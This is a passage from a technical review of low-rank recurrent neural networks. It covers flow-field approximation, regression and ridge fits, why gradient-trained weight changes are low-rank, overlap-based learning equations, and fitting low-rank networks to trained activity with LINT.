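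Beiran and colleagues apply this theorem to low-rank networks. The leak subtracts κ, so the function F must approximate G(κ) + κ for the latent variables to follow a chosen flow field G. A rank-R network with enough units can therefore approximate any continuous R-dimensional flow field on a bounded region.

A rank-R network with enough Gaussian populations can also approximate any such flow field. Each population acts as one hidden unit, with its mean m values as input weights, its mean input as offset, and its mean n values times its share of the units as output weights. The spread of values around the means replaces φ with a Gaussian average of φ, which is not a polynomial either, so the result still holds. The proof doesn't need the spread, but Beiran and colleagues point out that it can make the approximation more efficient.

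Without the offsets, a tanh network has F(−κ) = −F(κ), so κ = 0 is always a fixed point and every other fixed point has a mirror image. It therefore cannot follow even the simple flow field dκ/dt = 1 − κ, whose only fixed point, κ = 1, is stable.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem guarantees that a network exists. It does not give the number of units or populations, or a way to find their statistics.

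The approximation also holds only in a bounded region. Far from the origin, every tanh unit with a non-zero m saturates and F approaches a constant, so only the leak still changes with κ. Beiran and colleagues show that a network with a bounded, monotonic φ can approximate a flow field over the whole space only if that field also reduces to a pure leak far from the origin, which many flow fields of interest do not.

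A small error in the flow field can also change the network's long-term behaviour. It usually shifts an isolated stable point only slightly, but almost any error breaks up a line attractor and leaves a slow drift, as in the finite ring networks.

### Finding n by least squares

Take the target dκ/dt = κ − κ³, which has stable points at ±1 and an unstable point at zero. The leak already supplies −κ, so the recurrent term F must equal 2κ − κ³. Fix the values $m_i$ and $b_i$, choose K set points $\kappa_1, \dots, \kappa_K$ in the region of interest, and require

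$$\sum_{i=1}^N \phi(m_i\kappa_k + b_i)\,c_i = 2\kappa_k - \kappa_k^3, \qquad k = 1,\dots,K$$

The function φ acts only on known numbers, so the problem is linear in the unknown $c_i$ and can be solved by ordinary least squares. The Neural Engineering Framework uses the same idea. A rank-R network requires R separate regressions, one for each n vector, all with the same matrix of φ values.

A small example can be solved by hand. Because the target is odd, we can set the offsets to zero and use only positive set points. At 0.5, 1 and 1.5, F should be 0.875, 1 and −0.375. Use three groups of tanh units with m = ½, 1 and 2, and let c be the sum of the $c_i$ in each group. Matching F at the three set points gives three equations in three unknowns, which have an exact solution with c ≈ −24.0, 20.0 and −3.3. The resulting F stays within about 0.11 of the target everywhere between −1.5 and 1.5. A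 staircase of steep units would need about 20 steps for the same accuracy.

This solution is fragile. At κ = 1 the three groups contribute −11.1, +15.3 and −3.2, which add up to 1. If the middle weight is 5% too small, the sum drops to 0.24, and the network loses both stable points and decays to zero from any starting point.

Ridge regression avoids this by adding a penalty $\beta^2\sum c^2$ to the squared error, which favours small weights. The table compares the two fits, with β² = 0.001.

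| Fit | c for m = ½, 1, 2 | Stable points | Stable points with the middle weight 5% too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact at the set points | −24.0, 20.0, −3.3 | ±1 | Only 0 |
| Ridge regression | −8.0, 3.2, 2.0 | ±0.86 | ±0.81 |

The ridge solution puts the stable points in slightly the wrong place but keeps them when the weights are imprecise.

Outside the region, the exact fit no longer matches the target flow. At κ = 3, the target speed is −24, but the network moves at about −8. At κ = 10, the speeds are −990 and −17. The state still returns to the region, but much more slowly than under the target flow.

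### Regression on populations

The regression in the example sets the weights directly. Beiran and colleagues instead find the statistics from which a modeller can draw the weights. They choose the number of populations and randomly draw the mean and variance of each population's m values and inputs. They then use regression to find each population's mean n values and the covariances between n and m, a total of R(R+1) unknowns per population, or six at rank two. The variance of n does not affect the mean-field equation, so they keep it as small as the covariances allow.

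They tested this on the Van der Pol oscillator,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = (1-x^2)\,y - x$$

which has a limit cycle with a distinctly non-circular shape. The set points formed a grid of 30 by 30 between −3 and 3. Without a ridge penalty, the statistics grew extremely large as they added populations, and networks sampled from them had large errors. A strong penalty removed this problem and increased the mean-field error only slightly.

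With the penalty and 15 populations, the mean-field equation had a limit cycle similar to the target, though its shape and frequency were somewhat off. With 35 populations, the mean-field equation was much more accurate, but the simulated networks, with 2,000 units per population, did not necessarily improve, because sampling errors grew with the number of populations. Adding populations therefore helps only if the network also grows. The flow field was wrong outside the grid, as expected, but trajectories that started outside the limit cycle still converged to it.

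When the weights are sampled rather than set individually, no single unit is essential. Beiran and colleagues therefore argue that these networks are robust to the loss of individual neurons.

### Four tasks designed by hand

Regression needs a target flow field, but a task specifies only inputs and correct outputs. In 2018, Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic solved four progressively harder tasks without regression or training, by choosing how the connectivity vectors overlap with the inputs and the readout.

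The easiest is to respond to one stimulus and not to another, for which rank one is enough. The vector n overlaps with the input vector of the "go" stimulus, m overlaps with the readout, and m and n do not overlap with each other. Only the go stimulus then produces activity along m. For example, take a single Gaussian population with no random part and the erf function, let m equal the readout vector, and let n have covariance 2 with a go input of variance 1. The latent variable settles where

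$$\kappa = 2\,G(\kappa^2+1)$$

which gives κ ≈ 0.99 and an output of about 0.49. The other stimulus leaves both at zero, so any threshold in between separates the two.

The next task is to detect whether a noisy signal is strong enough. The network still has rank one, but m and n now overlap strongly, which gives it two stable states, as in Herbert and Ostojic's sparse detection network.

The last two tasks are the context-dependent versions of discrimination and noisy evidence integration. For these, Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic used the rank-two network whose context cue shifts the threshold for each stimulus. They conclude that the range of possible computations increases quickly with rank.

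In these designs the modeller chooses a few overlaps and leaves everything else random. This controls the number of stable states and how inputs move the network between them, but not the exact speed at every point.

### The smallest network and the infinite one

The regression does not determine the m values, the offsets or the number of units. In *Efficient Training of Minimal and Maximal Low-Rank Recurrent Neural Networks*, Arora and Pillow (2025) treat each unit as a random nonlinear function of κ, and the regression fits the flow field with a weighted sum of these functions. They then look for the network with the fewest units, and also solve the problem for infinitely many units.

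For the smallest network they use a variant of orthogonal matching pursuit. The basic algorithm works on a large pool of candidate units, each with its own m values and offset:

1. Compute the response of every candidate at all set points.
2. Pick the candidate whose response correlates best with the part of the target that the network does not yet reproduce.
3. Refit the output weights of all the chosen units by least squares.
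4. Repeat until the error is small enough.

The algorithm keeps every group it picks, so it can miss the best combination. In the example with m = ½, 1 and 2, it first picks the group with m = 2, which fits best alone, and then the group with m = ½. This pair has a total squared error of 0.24 at the set points, compared with 0.06 for the pair ½ and 1. Checking every combination would avoid this, but large pools have too many combinations to check.

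Infinitely many units sound harder, but the regression can be rewritten so that the units appear only through an average over their distribution. For two latent states κ and κ′, this average is the kernel

$$k(\kappa,\kappa') = E\big[\phi(m\kappa+b)\,\phi(m\kappa'+b)\big]$$

which measures how similarly the units respond to the two states. For the erf function and zero-mean Gaussian m and b that are independent of each other, it has a closed form,

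$$k = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\tfrac{\pi}{2}\,C}{\sqrt{\big(1+\tfrac{\pi}{2}\Delta\big)\big(1+\tfrac{\pi}{2}\Delta'\big)}}, \qquad C = \sigma_m^2\,\kappa\kappa' + \sigma_b^2$$

where Δ and Δ′ are the variances of the activations at κ and κ′. The fitted recurrent term is then a weighted sum of kernels, $F(\kappa) = \sum_k \alpha_k\, k(\kappa,\kappa_k)$, and finding the K weights $\alpha_k$ takes K linear equations, although the network has infinitely many units.

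If the n values are independent Gaussian numbers with variance proportional to N, then F is a Gaussian process, meaning a random function whose values at any set of points follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The kernel k gives the covariances of these values up to a constant factor. The network therefore defines a probability distribution over flow fields before any fitting, and one can compute how probable the target speeds are under it. Arora and Pillow adjusted the parameters of the activation functions to maximise this probability, and found that the adjusted parameters also improved the training of finite networks. They sped up training further by choosing the most informative activity patterns to train on.

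The online version of the method reached higher accuracy than FORCE with smaller networks. It also outperformed networks of similar size trained by backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, and took substantially less time to train.

### Noisy and chaotic targets

Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues found the opposite when they trained networks of 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096 units on the Van der Pol oscillator, 50 times at each size. Backpropagation gave a significantly lower error than ridge regression with random m values and offsets.

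The two results probably do not conflict, because the methods differ. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues train the feed-forward network F directly on the target speeds, without running the recurrent network. Gradients therefore do not have to pass through many time steps, where they can vanish or explode. Their gradient method also adjusts m and the offsets, which their regression leaves at random values. They cite earlier work in which regression beat backpropagation through time, which does run the recurrent network during training.

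Their method, first released in February 2026 under the name drift-diffusion matching, also handles noise. The target is a flow field f (the drift) plus random fluctuations of strength σ in every direction of the latent space (the diffusion). The training minimises

$$\big\|\,f(\kappa)+\kappa-F(\kappa)\,\big\| \;+\; \lambda\,\big\|\,\sigma^2\mathbb{1}-BB^T\big\|$$

where F now includes a constant term and B describes how the noise sources enter along the m vectors. The first term fits the flow field, and the second makes the noise equally strong in all latent directions. With two latent variables, 64 units and two noise sources, training adjusts 326 numbers.

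A network of 64 units reproduced the Van der Pol oscillator with noise. The other two targets were chaotic. The Lorenz system, whose trajectories alternate irregularly between two spiral lobes, needed 512 units, and the Dadras system, which has three lobes, needed 1,024. Both needed rank three, since a smooth flow field in two dimensions cannot be chaotic. The chaos in these networks comes from the low-rank part of the connections alone and stays within three dimensions, whereas in the phase diagram of Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic it comes from the random part and fills many dimensions. The evidence that the networks reproduce the chaotic systems is that simulated trajectories trace out the right shape. No approximate network can follow a particular trajectory for long, because a chaotic system amplifies every small error.

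Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues then designed flow fields as models of memory. In one, the state moves downhill on an energy landscape V with four wells, each representing a stored item. An input along the m vectors adds a constant vector a to the flow field, which is equivalent to tilting the landscape:

$$\frac{d\kappa}{dt} = -\nabla V(\kappa) + a = -\nabla\big(V(\kappa) - a\cdot\kappa\big)$$

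If the wells start at equal depth, the deepest well after the tilt is the one furthest in the direction of a. In a network of 256 units, switching the input moved the state from one well to another. If the tilt is too weak to remove the barrier between wells, the state crosses only when noise carries it over.

In the other design, the state visits the wells in a fixed order without any input, as a model of recalling a sequence. This needs a rotating flow R in addition to the downhill flow, and a careless choice would push the state out of the wells. To prevent this, they require

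$$\nabla\cdot(R\,\pi) = 0$$

where π is the long-run probability of each state without the rotation. Under this condition the rotation carries as much probability into every small region as out of it, so the state spends the same share of its time in each well as before. Networks of 128 units learned such cycles through three, four and five wells.

### Whether a constructed network is easier to understand

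The builder of a constructed network chooses its flow field, so the dynamics need no further explanation, and at rank one or two a single plot shows the whole field (Valente, 2022). The connections may still be hard to understand, depending on how the builder found them.

In the networks that Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic designed by hand, every overlap has a purpose. For example, removing the overlap between n and the go stimulus stops the network from responding to that stimulus. Weights found by regression have no such individual meaning. In the example with three groups, the weight of −24.0 does not correspond to any feature of the target and can only be interpreted together with the 20.0 that nearly cancels it. The ridge fit produces a similar flow field with the third weight positive instead of negative. If there are more units than set points, infinitely many sets of weights fit equally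 well, and the penalty determines which set the regression returns.

Grouping units into populations makes a network easier to interpret only if there are few populations. The Van der Pol network with 35 populations has 210 fitted statistics, and reading them one by one would not reveal a limit cycle. Beiran and colleagues caution that discrete populations may not be an appropriate description of a network that needs many of them. Orthogonal matching pursuit is meant to find networks with very few units, which leaves fewer parts to examine. But it selects units for accuracy, so they may not be interpretable, and the failure of any one unit matters more.

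Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues tried to interpret their trained connections by splitting them into a symmetric and an asymmetric part. Symmetric connections can only move the state downhill on an energy landscape, so the asymmetric part must account for all rotation. For the symmetric part, they used the closest symmetric matrix to J that keeps activity in the space of the m vectors, because averaging J with its transpose lets activity leave that space. In the Dadras network, the symmetric part pulled the state to a single fixed point. In the Lorenz network, it drove the state outwards without limit. Each attractor exists only when both parts act together.

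They also tested whether the asymmetry of the connections indicates how fast the target rotates. The target was the limit cycle with radius 1 and angular speed ω, with added noise, and they trained 100 networks at each of a range of ω values between 0 and 5. Faster rotation makes it easier to tell a recording of the latent variables from the same recording played backwards. But even for this simple flow field, the asymmetric share of the connections showed no clear relationship with ω.

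## Why ordinary training changes weights in few directions

Gradient descent can change every connection separately, so ordinary training does not fix a network's rank in advance, as someone constructing the network would. In 2020, Schuessler and colleagues studied how training changes the weights in practice. They trained networks of 256 units on the flip-flop, context-dependent decision and delayed comparison tasks, using Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. They then examined the weight change $\Delta W = J - J_0$, where $J_0$ and $J$ are the connection matrices before and after training.

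### Truncating the weight change

In the simplest version, all connections started at zero. After training on the flip-flop task, ΔW had two singular values much larger than the rest. When Schuessler and colleagues truncated ΔW to rank 2, the loss (the average squared error) was still close to zero. The context-dependent task needed rank 4, and the delayed comparison task needed rank 6.

The other networks started with random connections of strength g. Their final J is full-rank because $J_0$ is full-rank and training changes it only slightly. Schuessler and colleagues therefore kept $J_0$ intact and truncated only ΔW. They defined the functional rank as the truncation rank at which the loss falls below 5% of its value before training. It stayed between 2 and 10 on all three tasks, rising with g on the flip-flop task and changing less with g on the other two. A larger network trained to classify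 film reviews also had low-rank weight changes.

A small ΔW can have this much effect because it is concentrated in a few directions. At g = 0.9, the random matrix has a size of 14.4, but this is spread over 256 directions, and no eigenvalue is much larger than 0.9. A rank-one matrix of size 2 can have an eigenvalue of 2, which is enough to create two stable states.

### Shuffling the initial weights

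The trained network depends on a match between the low-rank change ΔW and the particular random matrix $J_0$ it started from. Schuessler and colleagues shuffled the entries of $J_0$ after training, which preserves their statistics, and left ΔW as it was. The loss rose sharply on all three tasks, except where the initial weights were very weak. A theory that treats $J_0$ as noise independent of ΔW leaves this match out.

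The initial weights also made training easier. As g increased, the networks learned in fewer steps and with a smaller ΔW, until g was large enough to make the untrained network chaotic. Learning then slowed again.

### Each gradient step is an outer product

Schuessler and colleagues explained these findings with a linear network that receives a constant input of 1 and must produce a chosen output $z^*$ once its activity has settled. Only J changes during training. Scale the input vector I and the readout vector w to length 1, and let the output be z = w·x. The activity settles where x = Jx + I, so

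$$x = (\mathbb{1}-J)^{-1} I, \qquad z = w^T(\mathbb{1}-J)^{-1} I$$

A small change δJ alters the output by $p^T\,\delta J\,x$, where $p = (\mathbb{1}-J^T)^{-1}w$. Entry $p_i$ is the amount by which the output would rise if unit i received one more unit of input. Gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac12(z^*-z)^2$ therefore changes the weights as

$$\frac{dJ}{d\ell} = (z^*-z)\;p\,x^T$$

where ℓ is the learning time, the number of steps times the step size. The connection from unit j to unit i changes in proportion to the error, to the influence of unit i on the output and to the activity of unit j. Every step is thus an outer product. The total change can still have a higher rank, because p and x turn as J changes.

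If J starts at zero, then p = w and x = I, and the first step is proportional to $w I^T$. This term projects the network's activity onto the input vector I and feeds the result back along the readout vector w. In a large network, two independent random vectors are almost perpendicular, so w·I ≈ 0 and all the term's eigenvalues are approximately zero. It therefore passes the input to the output but adds no memory.

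After this step, the activity x contains some w and the sensitivity p contains some I, so the next steps add terms in $ww^T$ and $II^T$. To second order in ℓ, the sum is still a single outer product,

$$\Delta W \approx (a\,w + b\,I)(a\,I + b\,w)^T$$

with b much smaller than a. The new terms only tilt the two vectors that are already there. A separate outer product appears at third order, and the two singular values begin as

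$$s_1 \approx z^*\ell, \qquad s_2 \approx \frac{(z^*\ell)^3}{12}$$

With a target of 0.5, the formulas of Schuessler and colleagues (including the higher-order corrections to $s_1$) give singular values of about 0.21 and 0.0013 at ℓ = 0.5. The output has by then reached about 44% of its target. The error goes to zero as the output approaches the target, so learning stops before the second direction has grown to a useful size.

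Tasks with several inputs and outputs have more starting vectors. In a linear network without initial connections, p and x are always combinations of the input and readout vectors, so the rank of ΔW cannot exceed the number of inputs plus outputs. That limit would be 4, 5 and 3 for the three tasks. The delayed comparison network used rank 6, so its nonlinearity must have added more directions, and the linear model does not predict how many.

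### How random weights speed up learning

With initial random weights, define $B = (\mathbb{1}-J_0)^{-1} = \mathbb{1} + J_0 + J_0^2 + \dots$. The first step becomes

$$\Delta W \approx \ell z^*\,(B^Tw)(BI)^T$$

This is again a single outer product, although $J_0$ has full rank. The vector $BI$ is the activity that the input evokes in the untrained network, and $B^Tw$ gives how strongly each unit already influences the output. Both vectors depend on $J_0$, which creates the match that shuffling destroys.

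Each pass through $J_0$ multiplies the length of a vector by about g and turns it in an unrelated direction. The squared length of BI is therefore

$$1 + g^2 + g^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g^2} = \beta$$

and $B^Tw$ has the same squared length. The output to first order is

$$z \approx w^TB\,\Delta W\,BI = \ell z^*\,\beta^2$$

It reaches the target at $\ell = 1/\beta^2 = (1-g^2)^2$. One factor of β arises because the weights change faster, and the other because a given change in the weights has more effect on the output.

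Shuffling replaces B with an unrelated matrix $B'$. The product $w^TB'B^Tw$ then equals 1 instead of β, and the same happens on the input side, so the output drops from $z^*$ to $(1-g^2)^2z^*$. The table gives these first-order predictions for three values of g.

| g | Learning time, relative to g = 0 | Size of ΔW, relative to g = 0 | Output after shuffling, as a share of the target | Loss after shuffling, as a share of the initial loss |
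|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.036 | 0.19 | 0.036 | 0.93 |

In simulations with 1,024 units, the predictions were accurate for learning time and the size of ΔW, but only rough for the loss after shuffling, especially with a large target. Training can fail for very large targets. With $z^*=4$ and g = 0.8, an eigenvalue of J reached 1, where $(\mathbb{1}-J)^{-1}$ diverges and the gradient explodes.

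Random initial weights can also supply directions that a task requires but the input and readout vectors lack. Schuessler and colleagues trained a linear network to produce a cosine wave after a pulse, using the same vector for input and readout. When the recurrent weights started at zero, training could only produce multiples of that vector's outer product with itself, which cannot generate oscillations, so learning failed. Learning succeeded when the random initial weights $J_0$ had strength g = 0.4 or 0.8, because multiplying the vector by $J_0$ created other directions.

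### Fixed directions throughout learning

The argument extends to nonlinear networks whose activity changes over time. Pellegrino, Cayco-Gajic and Chadwick's *Low Tensor Rank Learning of Neural Dynamics* writes the gradient as a sum over time of outer products, each between the firing rates at one moment and the sensitivity of the loss to each unit's activation at that moment. The r-th singular value of the gradient is at most the r-th singular value of the firing rates times the largest singular value of the sensitivities, and the same holds with the two exchanged. So if either quantity occupies few dimensions, the gradient does too. In simulated tanh networks, the singular values of both the firing rates and the sensitivities fell off roughly exponentially, even when the network was chaotic.

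This limits each step, but successive steps could still use new directions and accumulate a high rank. Pellegrino and colleagues therefore stacked the weight matrices from all stages of learning into one three-dimensional array, the weight tensor. The tensor has rank R if the matrix at stage k is

$$J^{(k)} = \sum_{r=1}^R c_r^{(k)}\,a_r b_r^T$$

so that the directions $a_r$ and $b_r$ never change and learning only adjusts their strengths $c_r$. For linear networks they prove an upper bound on this rank, and some networks reach it exactly. The bound can be high: it is 100 for an initial matrix of rank three with two inputs and two outputs. The ranks they measured were far lower.

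They then trained an unconstrained network to push a simulated hand towards a target. This first stage changed the weights by a matrix of rank 3. They added a sideways force proportional to the hand's speed, which the network had to adapt to, and later removed it. The weight changes over these stages had a tensor rank of 2 and were in different directions from those of the first stage.

Experimenters had recorded from the motor and premotor cortex of monkeys performing a similar task. A model with five fixed terms predicted held-out activity about as well as a model with separate weights for every trial. But a model whose weights never changed explained only about 5% less of the variance, so these recordings contain little information about learning. The fit also assumes that trials of the same type have the same input, so any gradual change in activity appears as a change in the connections.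 The mathematical results cover gradient descent, and it is an open question whether learning rules closer to those of real synapses also use few directions.

### Learning a time constant

A constant output requires no memory. Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Learning to Integrate in Recurrent Neural Networks*, analysed a task that does: a linear network receives white noise and must output a running sum of it that decays at rate $c^*$. For this the network needs an eigenvalue at $1-c^*$. All weights are trainable and start small, and in the early phase they follow

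$$\frac{dw}{d\ell} \approx \frac{I}{1+c^*}, \qquad \frac{dI}{d\ell} \approx \frac{w}{1+c^*}, \qquad \frac{dJ}{d\ell} \approx \frac{w I^T}{(1+c^*)^2}$$

The sum of w and I grows exponentially while their difference shrinks, so the two vectors become nearly equal. J develops a rank-one term along their shared direction. Because the growth is exponential, each tenfold reduction in the initial weights delays the end of this phase by the same amount.

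From then on, two numbers describe the whole network: the common length u of the two vectors and the decay rate c, which is one minus the outlying eigenvalue of J. The network responds to a pulse with $u^2e^{-ct}$, and the loss is

$$L = \int_0^\infty\big(u^2e^{-ct}-e^{-c^*t}\big)^2dt = \frac{u^4}{2c} - \frac{2u^2}{c+c^*} + \frac{1}{2c^*}$$

Without recurrent connections, c is 1. Learning lowers c to $c^*$ and brings u to 1. The loss stays on a long plateau and then drops abruptly, as it often does when recurrent networks learn long memories. To produce a decaying oscillation, the network needs a pair of outlying eigenvalues. A two-unit network reproduced the full network's learning on this task, but Bordelon and colleagues had to start the full network with two outliers already in place because the early phase was too hard to analyse.

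This mechanism operates only when the initial weights are weak enough. If $1-c^*$ already lies inside the disc of eigenvalues of $J_0$, the network can combine its existing time constants. When Bordelon and colleagues trained a network with g = 0.98 on a task that requires an eigenvalue of 0.7, no eigenvalue visibly moved. Such training is often called lazy, in contrast to the rich regime, in which a new outlier forms. They derived the threshold between the two regimes exactly for networks in which only the readout learns, but the evidence for it when all weights learn comes from simulations.

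Noise inside the network influences which direction the rank-one term takes. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics*, added noise that is stronger in some directions of state space than in others. With small initial weights, the components of w and I along a direction with noise variance s grow at the rate

$$-\frac{s}{4} + \sqrt{\frac{s^2}{16} + \frac{1}{(1+c^*)^2}}$$

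For $c^* = 0.2$, the growth rate is 0.83 without noise, 0.62 for s = 1 and 0.47 for s = 2. After ten units of learning time, the growth factor along the direction with s = 1 is more than four times that along the direction with s = 2. The weights therefore change mostly along the direction with the least noise, and the change is again approximately rank-one. If the noise is strong and training also penalises large weights, the best solution sets the input and readout weights to zero, and the network does not learn the task.

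### Large readout weights separate activity from output

In these linear theories the learned directions contain the readout vector. The learned activity can be nearly perpendicular to it if the readout weights start out large. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, begin from the identity

$$z = \rho\,\|w\|\,\|x\|$$

where ρ is the correlation between the readout vector and the activity. Noise during training keeps the activity from becoming very small. The correct output therefore requires a large ρ if the readout weights are small, and a small ρ if they are large.

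They tested this on five tasks with noisy tanh networks. In one task, the network's two outputs had to trace a circle, clockwise or anticlockwise depending on a cue. With small readout weights, the two directions in which activity varied most were enough to reconstruct the output almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.99$). They call such networks aligned. With large readout weights, which produced networks they call oblique, the two directions of greatest variance contained almost none of the output ($R^2 = 0.005$), and a good reconstruction needed eight directions. The main activity in the oblique network rotated the same way for both cues. Activity was still low-dimensional, with five dimensions covering 90% of its variance, compared with four in the aligned network.

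Lazy solutions, which feed-forward networks reach when their readout weights are large, were unstable in the recurrent networks. Training first produced a solution that was not robust to noise, then slowly replaced it with an oblique one. The oblique networks developed a negative feedback loop that suppressed fluctuations along the readout. Dynamics varied more across oblique networks that solved the same task than across aligned ones.

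The 2020 networks had readout weights as small as those of the aligned networks, so their results do not show how ΔW is arranged in oblique networks. Standard software initializes readout weights to large values by default. A plot of the largest activity patterns in a network trained with these settings may therefore show little of the activity that produces the output.

In recordings from monkeys, ρ ranged from 0.04 to 0.07 for motor cortex during a pedalling task and from 0.17 to 0.23 in brain-computer interface experiments, where the experimenters choose the readout and usually place it among the main activity patterns. The differences fit the theory, but the recordings did not fall into two clearly separate groups.

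### Ten overlaps describe learning at rank one

If the connections have rank one from the start, and training adjusts the vectors m and n instead of J, learning itself reduces to a few equations. Ger and Barak derived them. In a linear network with one input and one output, the loss depends only on the four overlaps $\sigma_{nm}$, $\sigma_{nI}$, $\sigma_{wm}$ and $\sigma_{wI}$. Write $L_{nm}$ for the slope of the loss with respect to $\sigma_{nm}$, and similarly for the others. Gradient descent then gives

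$$\frac{dm}{d\ell} = -\frac1N\big(L_{wm}\,w + L_{nm}\,n\big), \qquad \frac{dn}{d\ell} = -\frac1N\big(L_{nI}\,I + L_{nm}\,m\big)$$

By the product rule, the strength of the feedback loop changes as

$$\frac{d\sigma_{nm}}{d\ell} = -\frac1N\Big[\big(|m|^2+|n|^2\big)L_{nm} + \sigma_{mI}L_{nI} + \sigma_{wn}L_{wm}\Big]$$

where $|m|^2$ is the average squared entry of m. Three kinds of new quantity appear: the squared lengths of m and n, the overlap of m with the input vector, and the overlap of n with the readout. None of them affects the output. The equations for the other overlaps add the squared lengths of I and w, and after that nothing new appears. Four vectors have exactly ten pairwise products, counting each vector with itself, and these ten numbers determine each other's changes.

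Ger and Barak call an overlap loss-visible if it affects the output and therefore the loss, and loss-invisible if it affects only learning. Which overlaps are loss-visible depends on φ. When φ is the erf function and the weights are Gaussian, the average gain depends on the variance of the activations, and through it on $|m|^2$, $|I|^2$ and $\sigma_{mI}$.

| Overlaps | Linear network | Erf network |
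|---|---|---|
| $\sigma_{nm}$, $\sigma_{nI}$, $\sigma_{wm}$, $\sigma_{wI}$ | Visible | Visible |
| $\lvert m\rvert^2$, $\lvert I\rvert^2$, $\sigma_{mI}$ | Invisible | Visible |
| $\lvert n\rvert^2$, $\lvert w\rvert^2$, $\sigma_{wn}$ | Invisible | Invisible |

For a linear network of 500 units learning the response $e^{-0.2t}$, the ten equations reproduced the loss curve of the full simulation. Gradient descent applied directly to the four visible overlaps did not, because it ignores the factors that the invisible overlaps contribute. These factors can be large. If m and n both have squared length 1, doubling m and halving n leaves J unchanged but raises the sum of their squared lengths from 2 to 4.25, so the feedback loop learns at a different speed. If m is much longer than n at the start, training can also end at a different solution.

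Ger and Barak's two linear networks gave identical outputs before training resumed but differed in $|m|^2$ and $\sigma_{mI}$. When training resumed, one network's loss stayed on a plateau for a while, and the other's fell without one. The ten equations predicted both loss curves. Ger and Barak suggest using learning to probe real circuits, because two animals that behave identically may have different connections, and the difference could show in how they learn something new.

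### Traces of earlier training

The invisible overlaps can vary without affecting the output, so they might record what a network learned before. Ger and Barak tested this by training a linear network on a decay rate of 0.2, then 0.4, then 0.2 again. All ten overlaps returned to their earlier values, so they kept no trace of the training on 0.4.

A conserved quantity explains this. The loss of a linear network depends only on overlaps between a vector from the pair (w, n) and one from the pair (I, m). Gradient descent therefore changes each pair using only vectors from the other, and the changes cancel in the matrix

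$$K = ww^T + nn^T - II^T - mm^T$$

which keeps its initial value throughout training. For example, $|w|^2+|n|^2-|I|^2-|m|^2$ never changes. On this task, once the visible overlaps return to their old values, the conserved quantities force the invisible ones back too. The conservation holds for very small learning steps and plain gradient descent. When Ger and Barak added noise to the target, K changed and $|m|^2$ drifted downwards. Adam also broke the conservation, and the invisible overlaps then settled at new values.

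In erf networks the loss also depends on overlaps within the pair (I, m), so K is not conserved. Ger and Barak trained ten pairs of networks with identical starting overlaps. One network of each pair first learned a one-channel flip-flop and the other an integration task, and then both learned to imitate the same third network. A simple classifier could tell from the three invisible overlaps which task a network had learned first, even after a little noise was added. With the same noise, the visible overlaps gave only chance performance. Ger and Barak ran this experiment on the ten equations rather than on full networks, so the Gaussian assumption held by construction and was not tested.

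### Limits of the overlap equations

They tested the Gaussian assumption separately by training an erf network of 1,000 units on the one-channel flip-flop. With a learning rate of 0.05, the entries of all four vectors remained almost perfectly Gaussian, and the ten equations matched the loss. With a learning rate of 0.5, or with Adam, the entries became non-Gaussian and the reduced network no longer reproduced the output. This matters in practice because researchers often train with Adam, as Schuessler and colleagues did in 2020.

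The number of overlaps grows roughly with the square of the rank. A rank-two network with one input and one output has 21, nine of which are visible if the network is linear. Ger and Barak confirmed that the equations work for a linear network of this kind that learns a decaying oscillation, but they derived the nonlinear equations only for rank one. A rank-six network with one input and two outputs, like the truncated one for delayed comparison, would have 120 overlaps, far fewer than the number of weights but too many to interpret one by one.

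The overlap equations also assume the low rank that unconstrained training has to produce, and they leave out the random connections $J_0$. To cover the networks of 2020, they would have to include $J_0$ and track overlaps that pass through it, such as $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Ten numbers would not be enough even at rank one, because the first step of unconstrained training already puts powers of $J_0$ into both vectors. Other theories make different simplifications. For example, *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses mean-field theory to predict a network's output throughout slow, feedback-driven learning.

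## Reducing a trained full-rank network

Training may change a network's weights in only a few directions, but the trained matrix still contains the random matrix it started from. It therefore has full rank, and the equations for latent variables do not apply to it. To study such a network through a flow field, a researcher has to replace it with a low-rank network and check how well the replacement matches the original. The check can compare activity, task accuracy, the effects of damage, or responses to inputs not used in training. A match on one of these measures does not guarantee a match on the others.

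### Fitting activity instead of weights

Low-rank Inference from Neural Trajectories (LINT), which Valente and colleagues introduced in 2022, does not use the original connections at all. It fits a low-rank network to the original's activity:

1. Run the trained network on many trials (800 in their tests) and store the firing rate of every unit at every time step.
2. Set up a network with the same number of units, a connection matrix of rank R, and random vectors m, n and I. Give it the same input signals.
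3. Adjust m, n and I by gradient descent to minimise

$$L = \sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\Big(\phi\big(x^{(c)}_i(t)\big)-\phi\big(\hat x^{(c)}_i(t)\big)\Big)^2$$

where c runs over the trials and $\hat x$ is the activation in the low-rank network.

4. Repeat with higher ranks, and keep the smallest rank beyond which the fit barely improves.

With 512 units, one latent variable and four inputs, this adjusts 3,072 numbers. The original connection matrix has 262,144.

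The loss L does not include the correct output, so task accuracy is a separate check on the fit. A researcher can measure it by attaching the original readout vector to the fitted network, because unit i of the fitted network corresponds to unit i of the original.

### Which connections a fit recovers

Valente and colleagues first tested LINT on networks whose low-rank connectivity they already knew. They trained 512-unit low-rank networks on four tasks, using the lowest rank that solved each task, and fitted new networks of the same rank to the activity of the originals. In the table, R² is the share of variance in activity on new trials that the fitted network reproduces. The last two columns give the correlation between the original and fitted connections.

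| Task | Rank | R² | All connections | Effective connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence integration | 1 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Context-dependent decision-making | 1 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| Delayed comparison | 2 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| Delayed match-to-sample | 2 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.63 |

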